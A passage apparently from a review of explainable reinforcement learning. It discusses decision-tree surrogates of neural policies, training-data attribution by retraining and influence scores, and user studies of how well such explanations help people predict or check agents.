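The right features can also make a tree much smaller. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026), a guide to the model checker Storm, describes a task that involves picking several types of fruit. A tree for the policy that Storm computes has 15 layers. The researchers then added a test for each type that checks whether it has the most fruit left, and used a second tool to search for any policy that meets the requirement. Within a minute they had a small tree that amounts to picking whichever fruit is most plentiful. Both changes were needed because the standard tests couldn't express "most plentiful", and Storm's policy broke ties arbitrarily, in ways that no small tree could reproduce.

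An agent that sees only pixels has no named features. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) uses a neural network to compress four stacked Atari frames (28,224 numbers) into 16 features, then fits a tree to these features. One node might test whether feature 2 is below 6,900. A person can follow such a tree by hand and choose the right action without learning anything about the game, because the network that computes feature 2 is as opaque as the original policy.

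Qian and colleagues also have a language model put the trees into words. The INTERPRETER paper criticises a similar step in another method, arguing that the language model probably draws on what it already knows about the task. An explanation that Ms. Pac-Man is fleeing a ghost could sound right even if the tree does something else.

The alternative is an object extractor, a program that turns the screen into a list of objects and their coordinates. INTERPRETER and the 2025 experiments both use OCAtari, which reads the objects from the game's memory. Their Atari results therefore show what a tree can do when the vision problem is already solved. With a camera, the extractor would usually be another neural network, and the tree would act on that network's mistakes with no sign that they were mistakes.

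An extractor can also leave out something the agent needs. INTERPRETER gives two examples. If the extractor's list for Seaquest omits the oxygen bar, no tree can learn to surface when oxygen runs low. In Ms. Pac-Man, some extractors treat the maze walls as background, although the player has to steer around them. If the original network sees the full screen, it can react to the oxygen bar, and a tree without that information won't match its actions, however large the tree is.

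A longer list of features also takes more memory. Seaquest had 172 object features, which form 14,706 pairs, and INTERPRETER can test each pair. It ran out of memory on games like this until the researchers removed features that never change during play, which left Seaquest with 54 features and 1,431 pairs.

### The losing start in toy Pong

The toy version of Pong that Bastani and colleagues studied shows what can go wrong with a small, readable tree that seems perfect. A ball bounces around a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, with a paddle 8 units wide at the bottom and a wall in place of the opponent. The game ends if the paddle misses the ball. A neural network trained with policy gradients averaged the full 250 steps over 50 games, a perfect score. VIPER extracted a 31-node tree that also played perfectly.

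Bastani and colleagues then tried to prove that the tree never loses. They assumed that the ball starts in the upper half of the screen with a vertical speed of at least 1. If the ball returns to the upper half within 40 steps from every such start, the same argument applies again, and the game never ends. The ball's motion and the tree's choices follow linear rules within each region of the state space, so a solver can check every possible start, which testing cannot do because there are infinitely many.

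The solver found a starting position from which the tree loses. When the ball begins near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. The original network did not lose from this position.

Because the tree was readable, the researchers could find the cause, a region where it took a clearly poor action. They separately tried adding a test at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action in that region, and making the paddle one unit longer without changing the tree. After either repair, the solver proved that no losing start remained. Each check took less than five seconds.

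The losing start would have been a false alarm for someone who wanted to understand the network, since the fault arose in copying the network into a tree. The proof shows that the repaired tree never loses, so users can rely on it only if the tree controls the paddle. The network may still have losing starts, and Bastani and colleagues say they have no way of knowing.

### Fidelity in unfamiliar states

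An average fidelity score could easily have missed the fault in the toy Pong tree, because such scores usually cover ordinary play. Qian and colleagues fit their trees to 1,000 episodes of the network's own play. They argue that this keeps the tree faithful to what the agent does, but it does so only in familiar states. One of their Ms. Pac-Man agents took the same action throughout its recorded games, so a tree with a single leaf would match those records perfectly and reveal nothing about what the agent might do elsewhere.

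Few studies measure fidelity under changed conditions. *xSRL* (2024) does, though it explains agents with graphs rather than trees. It compares several agents, including one tested both with and without an attack. The graphs predicted actions most accurately for that agent without the attack, but even then only 63.4% of the predictions were correct.

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, show how much policies can diverge after acting identically. They trained 100 neural networks, differing only in their random seeds, to imitate the same optimal taxi driver, who has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. A model checker worked out every state each network could reach and what the network would do there. Eighty-two of the networks behaved identically, and all of these were certain to complete the five jobs.

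The 82 networks still differed in how strongly their outputs responded to each feature. Only 21 of them appear to have ranked all ten features in the same order as another network. But the differences were often small. All 21 ranked the feature that marks the end of the task first, and fuel second or third.

Gross and colleagues then gave five of the networks, each with a different ranking, more jobs than they had trained for. The table shows each network's probability of completing all of them:

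| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0 |

An optimal driver would still be certain to finish ten. Gross and colleagues did not test whether networks with the same ranking stay closer together, so the experiment doesn't show that the different rankings caused the different failures. But it does show that perfect agreement on one task can end as soon as the task gets longer, so a surrogate tree with 100% fidelity over five jobs could be just as wrong about its network on the seventh. A tree that has replaced the network might also fail on the seventh job, but a person or a solver can check beforehand what the tree would do.

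## Whether the named training data really caused the decision

A researcher can check whether a decision tree is right about its network by comparing the actions the two choose. A claim about training data is harder to check because it takes new training runs. Deshmukh and colleagues retrain the agent without each cluster of trajectories in turn, so they base each attribution on the effect of removing a cluster. But an agent can change its action after a removal for reasons unrelated to what the removed trajectories contained.

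### The removal test and its controls

Training a neural network is partly random. The random seed, a number that fixes the program's random choices, determines the initial weights and the order in which the agent sees its data. Two agents trained on the same data with different seeds may act differently in the same state, especially if two actions are almost equally good. Deshmukh and colleagues start all their networks from the same initial weights, which removes one source of chance. But leaving out even one trajectory changes the later batches, and small differences can grow over thousands of updates.

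A changed action is therefore evidence only if it happens more often than chance would produce. For an action a in state s, let p(D) be the share of agents, each trained on the dataset D with a different seed, that choose a in s. The effect of a cluster S on the decision is then

effect(S) = p(D) − p(D without S)

Suppose 18 of 20 agents steer left after training on all the data, but only 5 of 20 after training without S. The effect is 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65, which is large. Now suppose 8 of 20 steer left with all the data and 7 of 20 without S. The effect is only 0.05, yet someone who trained one agent of each kind could easily see the action change from left to something else and attribute the change to S.

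This calls for two controls. The first is to retrain on the full data with new seeds, which shows how often the action changes when no trajectories are removed. The second is to remove a random set of as many trajectories as S contains. If this changes the decision as often as removing S does, the decision depended on the amount of data and not on the behaviour in S. Irfan and colleagues used a control of the second kind with their driving agent. They removed equal numbers of bad experiences at random, and no decision changed.

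### The Seaquest results without controls

For Seaquest, Deshmukh and colleagues trained one agent on all the data and one without each of the eight clusters. They then did the same with a second learning algorithm. The estimated return in this table is the agent's own estimate at the start of the game, not a score from play:

| Cluster left out | Actions changed, main agent | Estimated return, main agent | Estimated return, second agent | Decisions attributed, main agent |
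|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.5% | −41% | −31% | 11% |
| 1 | 89.8% | −33% | −57% | 5% |
| 2 | 92.3% | −22% | −27% | 4% |
| 3 | 94.0% | −97% | −19% | 3% |
| 4 | 89.9% | −32% | −12% | 10% |
| 5 | 92.5% | +2% | −12% | 31% |
| 6 | 92.4% | −18% | −30% | 10% |
| 7 | 92.5% | +4% | −19% | 26% |

Whichever cluster is left out, the retrained agent disagrees with the original about nine times in ten. Seaquest has 18 actions, so two agents that chose actions at random would disagree only slightly more often, 94.4% of the time.

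In each state, removing a single cluster changes the action for an average of 7.4 of the eight clusters. The named cluster therefore meets a criterion that nearly all the others also meet, and the choice among them depends mostly on the tie-breaking rule.

The high rate of disagreement may partly come from near-ties between actions. The original agent's value estimates for the replacement actions are on average only 1.6 to 1.9 points below those for its own actions, compared with an estimated return of 86.0 at the start. Steering left and steering left while firing may often be worth about the same, so almost any disturbance could switch the agent from one to the other.

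The two clusters with the most attributed decisions, 5 and 7, are also the only ones whose removal raises the main agent's estimated return, from 86.0 to 87.3 and 89.2. They could still have caused the decisions, since bad data can also do so. But the paper's statement that the original agent's estimate matches or exceeds those of the retrained agents in all three main tasks is true only in the grid-world, because these two removals and some in HalfCheetah raised the estimate.

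The results for the second algorithm make the attributions look less secure. Its shares of attributed decisions are close to the main agent's, but the effects of removing clusters on estimated return are much less similar. Removing cluster 3 lowers the main agent's estimated return by 97% and the second agent's by 19%. Ranking the clusters by this loss for each agent gives two orders with a rank correlation of only 0.24, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With one training run per cell, we can't tell whether the algorithms use the data differently or the numbers would vary this much between seeds.

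Neither control appears in the paper or its appendix, which covers training details, pictures of the clusters, the second algorithm and Breakout. A fair test on Seaquest might train with five seeds on the full data, on each of the eight clusters and on each of eight random sets of matching sizes. That would take 85 training runs, compared with nine for the published table. This is a lot of computation, but much less than searching through subsets of trajectories would take.

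### The other tasks

Breakout shows the same pattern as Seaquest. It has four actions, so two players choosing at random would disagree 75% of the time, and removing a cluster changed between 67% and 76% of actions. On average, about eight of the 11 removals change the action in a given state.

In HalfCheetah, the squared difference between the two agents' torques ranged from 0.48 to 1.35. For two agents that set a torque at random between −1 and 1, it would average 0.67. The paper's formula doesn't make clear whether the published figures are averages or sums over the six torques. If they are averages, four of the ten removals produced an agent that differed from the original by more than random torques would. If they are sums, the differences are much smaller than random torques would produce.

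The grid-world results are far better evidence. Removing a cluster changed the action in only one to seven of the 49 cells, so a change is informative. The paper also reports how much lower the original agent's value estimates are for the new actions, averaged over all the cells. Without cluster 3, this average drop was 0.071. Only five cells changed, so the drop was about 0.70 per changed cell, equal to the penalty for seven ordinary moves. Without cluster 0, two cells changed, with a drop of only about 0.03 each. The old and new actions in those two cells were probably nearly tied, so a new seed might also have changed the choice.

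So cluster 3 is a plausible cause of several decisions, and it received 37.5% of the attributions. Cluster 6 received 50%, but each of its six changes involved a loss of only about 0.17, less than the loss from two moves. The estimated returns also suggest that cluster 3 mattered more than cluster 6. Removing cluster 3 lowered the estimate at the start by 7%, and removing cluster 4 lowered it by 2%. Each of the other eight removals, including that of cluster 6, lowered it by less than half a percent.

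### What the two replications found

Both 2024 replications had the original code only for the grid-world, so in other environments a different result could come from differences in the code.

Feng and colleagues repeated the grid-world, Seaquest and HalfCheetah experiments and concluded that the method is effective. They also ranked the trajectories within a cluster, which is useful because attributing a decision to a whole cluster leaves the reader with many trajectories to look through.

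Abdel Sadek and colleagues were more cautious. They added Breakout and Q*Bert, an Atari game about hopping between cubes, and examined the original paper's claims separately. Three of the claims concern the data:

- Training on fewer trajectories lowers the estimated return at the start.
- The trajectories in a cluster show similar behaviour.
- Trajectories far from a state can influence the decision there.

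They found partial support for each claim. They also report how results varied across seeds, which the original tables leave out. A reader needs this spread to judge the first claim, because a drop of half a percent after a removal is weak evidence if changing the seed moves the estimate by as much.

Even if fully supported, the first claim would be weak evidence about causes, because most agents do worse with less data, whichever trajectories are missing. The claim is relevant to an explanation only if removing the named cluster lowers performance more than removing a random set of the same size.

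For the third claim, Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured the distance between a state and the trajectories that the method attributes to it. The measurements support the observation that the method can pick distant trajectories, but they do not show that the attributions are correct, because a method that picked trajectories at random would often pick distant ones too.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also note that attributing each decision to one cluster misses decisions that depend on a pair of clusters. Testing every pair would take 45 more retrainings in the grid-world, which has ten clusters, and 28 in Seaquest. This is practical in the grid-world, and it might explain the cells where removing any one cluster leaves the action unchanged.

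### How well gradient scores predict retraining

Gradient scores don't require retraining, so whether they identify causes depends on how well they predict what retraining would do. The accuracy of those predictions is hard to measure for single records. Liu and colleagues point out that removing one record usually changes the final policy very little, while the randomness of new experience changes it a lot.

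They therefore remove many records at once and use the linear datamodeling score (LDS). It takes three steps:

1. Draw random subsets of the training records, and add up the influence scores in each subset.
2. Remove each subset, retrain, and measure the change in a target.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the summed scores and the measured changes.

Suppose the summed scores of three subsets are −4, 1 and 6, and removing each one changes the target by −0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 respectively. The first subset ranks lowest in both lists, but the other two switch places, so the LDS is 0.5. The test assumes that influences roughly add up, which may not hold when many records contain the same information.

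Liu and colleagues trained simulated robots for two rounds with the version of PPO that has a KL penalty. They drew 100 subsets of 4,096 records and retrained 32 times without each, letting the altered agent collect its own data in the second round. With three seeds, that comes to 9,600 retrainings per robot. These are the results:

| Score | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | −0.03 | −0.06 |
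| TracIn | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| RL-IF, optimisation effect only | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| RL-IF, with the sampling effect | 0.19 | 0.22 |

RL-IF, which follows a record's effect through later updates, clearly does better than TracIn, which doesn't. On Ant, TracIn's result has a standard error of 0.10, so it may be no better than random.

All these correlations are weak. A correlation of 0.22 means the scores account for about 5% of the variation in the ranks. If the scores and the changes are roughly normally distributed, someone who used RL-IF to guess which of two subsets matters more would be right about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

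Some of the weakness may come from noise in the measurements. Averaging over 32 retrainings doesn't remove all of it, so even a perfect score would fall short of a correlation of 1. Correlating the results from two halves of the retrainings would show how much of the shortfall is noise.

A score could also do well on this test and still be a poor guide to the few records behind a particular decision. With the settings listed for these robots, two rounds produce 8,192 records, so each subset would be half the data. The target measures how good the policy is, not whether the agent takes a particular action in a particular state.

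The results were stronger on FrozenLake, where Liu and colleagues could remove single records. They used 256 retraining runs and again let the altered agent collect new data. The ordinary correlation with the measured effects was 0.54 for TracIn, 0.46 for RL-IF with only the optimisation effect, and 0.69 for the full version. The standard errors of the first two are about 0.16, so the difference between them could be due to chance. In a separate test with all the later data kept fixed, TracIn's estimates matched the retraining results well over one round but not over several, while RL-IF's correlation declined slowly over five rounds.

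### Two meanings of removal

That last test differs from the others in a way that matters for any agent that collects its own data. After removing a record, a researcher can either feed the agent the same later experience as before, which Rege calls replay, or let the altered agent keep acting and learn from whatever it encounters, which Rege calls recollection.

Replay and re-collection are equivalent when the dataset is fixed, but they measure different effects when the agent learns online. Replay measures how a record affected the agent's learning from the data that followed. Re-collection also includes the record's effect on which data the agent collected afterward. Someone who asks whether the agent would have acted differently without a certain experience usually means the effect that re-collection measures.

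Rege proves that the two answers can even have opposite signs. The proof uses a two-armed bandit, a task in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, here called A and B. A always pays 1, and B pays 1 most of the time. The policy is a single number p, the probability of pulling A. After a pull that pays, the agent adjusts the log-odds of p:

- If it pulled A, log(p / (1 − p)) rises by η / p.
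- If it pulled B, log(p / (1 − p)) falls by η / (1 − p).

A pull that pays nothing leaves p unchanged. The agent starts with p = 0.25, pulls A and gets paid, and the learning rate η is such that p rises to 0.5. It then makes one more pull with a much larger learning rate. With a rate of 2 and a 95% chance that B pays, Rege's formulas give these final values of p:

| Second pull | With the first update | Without it |
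|---|---|---|
| A, paid | 0.982 | 0.999 |
| B, paid | 0.018 | 0.023 |
| B, not paid | 0.500 | 0.250 |

The second pull almost completely decides the outcome. In the first two rows, p ends up slightly higher without the first update. When A is rewarded, for example, the increase is η / p, so it is larger if A was less likely.

Replay keeps the original chances of the second pull, which are 50% for A and 50% for B. The average final p is 0.512 with the first update and 0.516 without it. By this measure, the first pull made the agent slightly less likely to choose A.

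Under recollection, an agent without the first update still has p = 0.25, so it pulls A only a quarter of the time, and its average final p is 0.275. The first pull therefore raised the probability of A from 0.275 to 0.512, mainly by making a second pull of A more likely. Replay leaves out this effect because it fixes the second pull in advance.

The main text of Rege's paper attributes the change of sign to the agent learning from an unrewarded pull. This doesn't match the proof, because the agent learns nothing from such a pull in this bandit. The proof requires a large second learning rate and a lever B that gives a reward almost every time.

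### When replay can never give the answer

Rege proves that running more replays cannot, in general, answer the second question, even for someone who knows how likely every future was and how the altered agent would learn from each one.

The proof compares tasks that differ in one number, g. The learner's state is also a single number, which is 0 after the normal first update and would be −1 without that update. In the second round, the environment produces a 1 with probability σ(g × state), where σ is the logistic function, and otherwise a 0. This outcome is the final result.

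In the normal run, the state is 0, so the outcome is 1 half the time for every g. Replay also gives the same results for every g, because removing the first update changes nothing once the outcome is fixed. But if the altered learner collects its own outcome, the chance of a 1 is 12% for g = 2 and 88% for g = −2. Removing the update therefore has opposite effects in these two tasks, but their logs and replays are identical, so no calculation from the logs and replays can distinguish the tasks.

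### When logs are enough

The example works because the environment responds directly to the learner's internal state. Rege shows that logs can be enough when the learner affects the future only through its actions. The next situation and reward may then depend on everything the agent has done, but not on its network's weights. Most simulated robots and games appear to meet this condition, since the network affects the physics only through the torques it chooses. An opponent that adapts to the agent's weights would not meet it. Neither would a training program that picks tasks based on the agent's skill, unless the researchers know the rule it uses.

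Under this condition, the researcher can reweight each recorded future by a ratio:

weight = the altered agent's probability of the recorded actions / the original agent's probability of them

In the bandit, the altered agent pulls A with probability 0.25 and the original with 0.5, so futures in which A was pulled get a weight of 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5, and those in which B was pulled get 0.75 / 0.5 = 1.5. With these weights, the average final p in the replay results is 0.275, the same as under recollection.

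The method requires knowledge of how the agent learns and chooses actions, which the agent's developers have. It also requires overlap, meaning that the original agent had some chance of producing every future that the altered agent might produce. The average is taken over many possible futures from the same point, but a training run normally records only one.

Long futures also make the answer harder to estimate. If the altered agent is just 1% more likely to take each of 2,048 recorded actions, that future gets a weight of 1.01^2048, or about 700 million. A few recorded futures could therefore dominate the estimate. The theorem shows that the logs determine the answer in principle, but extracting it from the logs of a full PPO run would be very hard.

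### How much the difference matters in practice

The bandit example depends on extreme settings. Rege also proves that under ordinary settings in the bandit, where the learning rate η is small and the policy never gets close to certainty, the gap between the two answers is of order η². Halving the learning rate then cuts the gap to about a quarter. A record's influence shrinks only in proportion to η, so replay becomes a good approximation.

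This fits what Liu and colleagues found. Their optimisation effect corresponds to replay, and their sampling effect is what recollection adds. Including the sampling effect made no visible difference on the two robots, where the learning rate was 0.0001, but it helped on FrozenLake, where the rate was 0.005. The comparison isn't exact because the robots learned with Adam and the FrozenLake agent with plain gradient descent. Liu and colleagues also found that the loss curves far less sharply on FrozenLake, which is another reason the sampling effect is relatively more important there.

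However, these tests gave the sampling effect little time to grow. With only two rounds, a record removed from the first round can change the data of just one later round. The robots in the filtering experiments trained for 500 rounds. Liu and colleagues' theorem limits the sampling effect, as a share of the most that the optimisation effect could be, to

e^α × H^α − 1

where H is the number of later rounds and α is a constant that depends on the task and the learning rate. For α = 0.1, the limit is 18% after two rounds and 106% after 500. The true effect may be far below this limit, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that replay stays accurate over a whole training run.

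Rege suggests a compromise in which the altered agent affects the data for the next L rounds, and the original agent determines the probability of each new experience after that. With L = 0 this is replay, and with L equal to all the remaining rounds it is recollection. The error comes only from the rounds left out, and it is small if the change to the agent fades, if the change barely affects the agent's data, or if the different futures lead to similar results. On this view, the single-round scores of Hu and colleagues are approximations with a small L.

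## Whether these explanations help people understand or check an agent

Even a correct explanation may not help the person who reads it. To show that it does, researchers have to give people a task, such as predicting the agent's next action, finding a fault or making a decision, and compare those who see the explanation with those who see a different one or none. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) randomly assigned 37 people to see explanations and 33 to see none, to test whether the explanations helped people recognise why an agent had failed. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) used a debugging task to compare a tool for querying a driving agent's behaviour with video summaries from HIGHLIGHTS. Neither experiment tested explanations based on trees or training data, but both designs would suit such explanations.

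Ratings are easier to collect but provide less evidence of whether an explanation helps. In *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, participants preferred decision trees to two other kinds of explanation. The researchers caution that this is only a preference, and that nobody has yet established whether the trees improve understanding or clinical performance.

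### Guessing which trajectories mattered

Deshmukh and colleagues tested their trajectory explanations on ten people who knew the grid-world well. For a given move, participants saw two trajectories to which the method attributed the move, one random trajectory and one from a different cluster. They chose an attributed trajectory as the best explanation 70% of the time. In a second task, they marked every trajectory that seemed relevant. On average, nine of the ten marked one of the attributed trajectories, but the other was often marked by no more people than a random one.

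Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the study with 20 people, most of them with a technical education, and two cells of the board. In about 72.5% of answers to the first question, people named an attributed trajectory, and in about 63% of cases they identified all the attributed trajectories. The results were similar to the original ones, but the team considered even 20 people too few to support the claim that humans can identify the trajectories behind a decision.

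Two of the four options were attributed trajectories, so guessing would score 50% on the first question. Guessing alone would be unlikely to score 72.5% on 40 answers, so people probably recognised something. They may have recognised only that the trajectories resembled the situation. The method shows the trajectories in a cluster that best match the situation, and these would look relevant even if removing the cluster had no effect on the agent.

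The main problem is that an attribution can match human guesses and still be false, which a larger sample would not fix. People can judge which trajectory would be a sensible reason for a move, but the agent may have learned the move from something else. Only retraining can test that. Deshmukh and colleagues also interpret the results in a way that no outcome could contradict. They take the 70% agreement as a sign that human understanding aligns with the real causes, and the other 30% as people failing to identify those causes, which they say shows the need for tools like theirs. By the same reasoning, no agreement at all would have shown an even greater need.

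Two designs that neither study used would be more informative. One would show attributed trajectories to one group and random ones to another, then ask both groups to predict the agent's moves in new cells. The other would ask people which trajectories to delete to correct a fault, then delete them and retrain the agent.

### Predicting an agent from its tree

Researchers have tested tree explanations more thoroughly. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Silva and colleagues, who developed differentiable trees, gave 15 people three policies for cart-pole: a hardened tree, a list of rules and a neural network with simplified weights. For each policy, participants worked out by hand what the agent would do in five states. They rated the tree and the list as significantly more usable and interpretable than the network, and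 finished significantly faster with them.

The results cover ratings and times but not how many answers were right, so they show that a tree is less tedious to follow but not whether people follow it more accurately. The comparison favored the network because participants worked through a simplified version. The full network would have required much harder arithmetic, and participants who saw it afterwards said they would have given up.

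A much larger study did measure accuracy. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) recruited 231 people online and showed them a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane highway. Participants watched four short clips and predicted the car's next few actions after each. They then answered the same questions with an explanation of the car's policy. Each person received the explanation in one of four formats: a decision tree of depth 3, a paragraph of text, a simplified and indented text, or a program of if-else statements. All four contained the same rules, so any difference between the groups came from the format.

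The main score takes confidence into account:

score = Σ (c × δ) after the explanation − Σ (c × δ) before it

Both sums run over the four questions. δ is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and c is the person's confidence, from 0.2 to 1. Someone who was wrong with a confidence of 0.6 and then right with a confidence of 0.8 gains 0.8 − (−0.6) = 1.4 on that question. The total can range from −8 to 8.

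People scored about 2.5 points higher with the tree than with the simplified text, and answered about 1.3 more of the four questions correctly. People with the program also scored higher than those with the simplified text, by about 1.4 points. Yet people rated the simplified text as more useful than either the tree or the program. A developer who chose the format that users rated most useful would have chosen one that left them worse at predicting what the car would do.

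Tambwekar and Gombolay also report that people with little computer science experience had better "relative prediction scores" with the simplified text than with the tree. But only 46 of the 231 participants had any such experience, and participants overall still did better with the tree. The finding may therefore mean that the tree's advantage was smaller among inexperienced people, not that they did better with the text.

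The study has no group that answered the questions twice without an explanation, so some of the improvement may come from practice, though this doesn't affect the comparison between formats. More importantly, the tree was the car's actual policy, which a person had specified in an earlier study. A surrogate tree only approximates the policy, so it could mislead even a reader who follows it perfectly.

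### Reading a tree while working with the agent

People who work with an agent have to read its explanation while doing something else. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) studied this in the game Minecraft, where a robot collected and crafted materials while a person built a house. They wrote the robot's policy by hand as two decision trees with four leaves each. One tree inferred what the person was doing, and the other used that inference to choose the robot's action.

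In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play under each of three conditions: with no explanation, with a short phrase describing the robot's current decision, and with the trees on screen. Every two minutes, the display went blank and they answered questions. The explanations made no significant difference to how well people knew the current situation, which they could already see. Both kinds of explanation helped people understand how the robot made decisions, but only the trees significantly improved their predictions of what it would do next.

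In the second experiment, 30 other people played alongside the robot, and the researchers measured how long each team took to finish the house. The 13 slower players, whom the researchers call novices, finished significantly faster with the short phrases than with either the trees or no explanation. The trees did not make them significantly faster than no explanation did. The 17 experts took longer with explanations than without. They were also slower when the screen showed both of the robot's trees than when it showed only one.

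The most likely reason is that people who were building had to look away from their work to read the trees, while people who only watched could study them. Experts may also have had little to learn from the trees, because the robot was designed to cooperate in ways they would already expect. Even so, participants overall rated the robot with the trees as more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot with no explanation.

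The results for experts and novices are less certain than the overall pattern suggests. The researchers divided the players after noticing two clusters in their building times, and both groups were small. The comparison in which experts slowed down combined the phrases with the trees, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the trees.

A tree might be more useful if people could change it. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 50 people played Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup together. Some people had a partner whose policy was a tree trained by reinforcement learning, and some of those people could edit the tree between rounds. Teams with an editable tree improved over the rounds and did better than teams with a fixed one. But teams with a neural network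 partner did better still, and every trained partner did worse than a simple hand-written strategy for cooperating.

The weakness was partly in what the agents had learned. In one kitchen, two scripted cooks who shared ingredients scored 408, against 306 for two who worked separately, yet agents trained with an existing method mostly worked alone. An explanation can show this problem but can't fix it. The trees were also limited as explanations because each leaf held probabilities for several actions, so even someone who read a tree perfectly could not always say what the agent would do next. Trees with one fixed action per leaf had performed worse in training.

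*Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also paired people with tree policies in Overcooked. The full method, which predicts its human partner's actions and chooses its own accordingly, had a higher average reward than two reduced versions in all five kitchens, although not every difference was statistically significant. This is evidence that a tree can be a good partner, but reward doesn't measure whether people understood the tree or whether understanding it would have helped them.

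### Putting the tree into words

Many people prefer text, so another option is to extract a tree and have a language model describe the relevant part. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) use DAGGER to train a tree to imitate an agent. They then give the tests on the path to the current action to a language model, which writes a short explanation. In their study, participants predicted the agent's next actions more accurately with these explanations, and found them about as helpful for making predictions as explanations by a human expert.

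The same study found that people struggled to recognise false statements in the explanations, which were often wrong about the agent's aims. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, an expert checked 20 explanations of an agent that was exploring with a long-term goal. Explanations based on the tree's path correctly identified the agent's strategy in 90% of cases, compared with 20% without the path. They identified its specific goal in only 25% of cases, compared with 15% without the path.

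GPT-4, a model from 2023, wrote these explanations, and newer models may make fewer mistakes. But a path contains only the tests that led to one action, so if the goal doesn't follow from those tests, even a better model has to guess it.

### Checking a gear table

A tree can help engineers by turning a policy into a form they already know how to check. Laflamme, Doppler and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable reinforcement learning for powertrain control engineering*, trained neural networks to choose gears in a simulated car with an automatic transmission. The safety standard for vehicle software does not cover machine learning, so manufacturers still rely on look-up tables, which engineers fill in and adjust by hand. The researchers therefore copied each network into a tree and converted the tree into a table.

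The conversion collects every threshold that the tree uses and divides each feature's range at those points. If feature i has Nᵢ thresholds, the table has

(N₁ + 1) × (N₂ + 1) × (N₃ + 1)

entries. A tree of depth 3 had two thresholds for the car's speed, four for engine speed and one for the accelerator pedal, so its table had 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 entries. This is the half for a pedal pressed no more than halfway, with the chosen gear in each cell:

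| Engine speed, rpm | Up to 20.45 km/h | 20.45 to 39.54 km/h | Above 39.54 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2,091 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 2,091 to 3,485 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 3,485 to 3,545 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 3,545 to 3,667 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Above 3,667 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The 5 in the bottom right corner of the table is out of place. During a standard test drive, it made the car drop to fifth gear at high speed, while both the network and the existing control program stayed in eighth, so the error came from copying the network. Laflamme and colleagues suggest that engineers could change the entry to 8 and check that the policy improves. The 3,545 rpm threshold is also redundant, because the rows on either side of it are identical in both halves of the table.

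On the test drive, the table's policy got 40.9 miles per gallon, compared with 38.8 for the existing program and 46.5 for the network. It was also the only one of the three that never strayed too far from the required speed. The readable policy therefore lost most of the network's fuel savings but still improved on the existing program. Trees reliably matched their networks only from a depth of about 9. A tree of that depth can have up to 511 thresholds. If these were all different and spread evenly over the three features, the table would have about five million entries.

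The researchers, two of whom work at Bosch Engineering, judged this explanation themselves, and all the driving was simulated. To test it independently, someone else could plant several wrong entries in tables of different sizes and count how many an engineer finds.

### Choosing sensors for a heating system

In a master's thesis, *Rule Extraction and Feature Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Stieger (2025) examined an existing agent that controls heating, ventilation and air conditioning in an office. On a year of held-out test data, a tree of depth 6 chose the same control strategy as the agent 90% of the time. Both the trees and a gradient-based measure of feature importance indicated that carbon dioxide levels influenced the agent most. Stieger suggests this is because carbon dioxide shows which rooms are occupied, and empty rooms don't need heating.

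This led to a proposal to keep only nine sensors, dropping more than 70% of the inputs. Stieger replaced all the other sensors' readings with their averages and ran the original agent on the result. The agent chose the same strategy 97% of the time, and its temperature settings changed by about 0.75 °C on average. This tests directly whether the agent needs the other sensors, so it is a better check than asking whether the tree looks sensible. It doesn't test the explanation about occupancy. Outdoor carbon dioxide also ranked high, and it can't by itself show whether anyone is in a room.

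Stieger had no access to the simulated building, so the effects on comfort and energy use remain unknown. The thesis also doesn't report a trial with building operators. Experiments on standard tasks show that a tree can be a poor guide to which inputs an agent needs. On cart-pole, new agents did just as well without the feature the tree ranked lowest. But on LunarLander, agents trained without the tree's two lowest-ranked features did much worse than agents trained without the two features the gradient-based measure ranked lowest. Combining both rankings worked best across the two tasks.

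### Finding the shortcut in Pong

After reading the program that INTERPRETER extracted for Pong, the researchers repaired it by making one of its tests use the ball instead of the opponent's paddle. The heating study did not attempt a repair. But the people who read the Pong program were experts in the method, and the shortcut of relying on the opponent's paddle was already known from work Delfosse and colleagues published in 2024. Someone new to the game might think a test on the opponent's paddle was good tactics.
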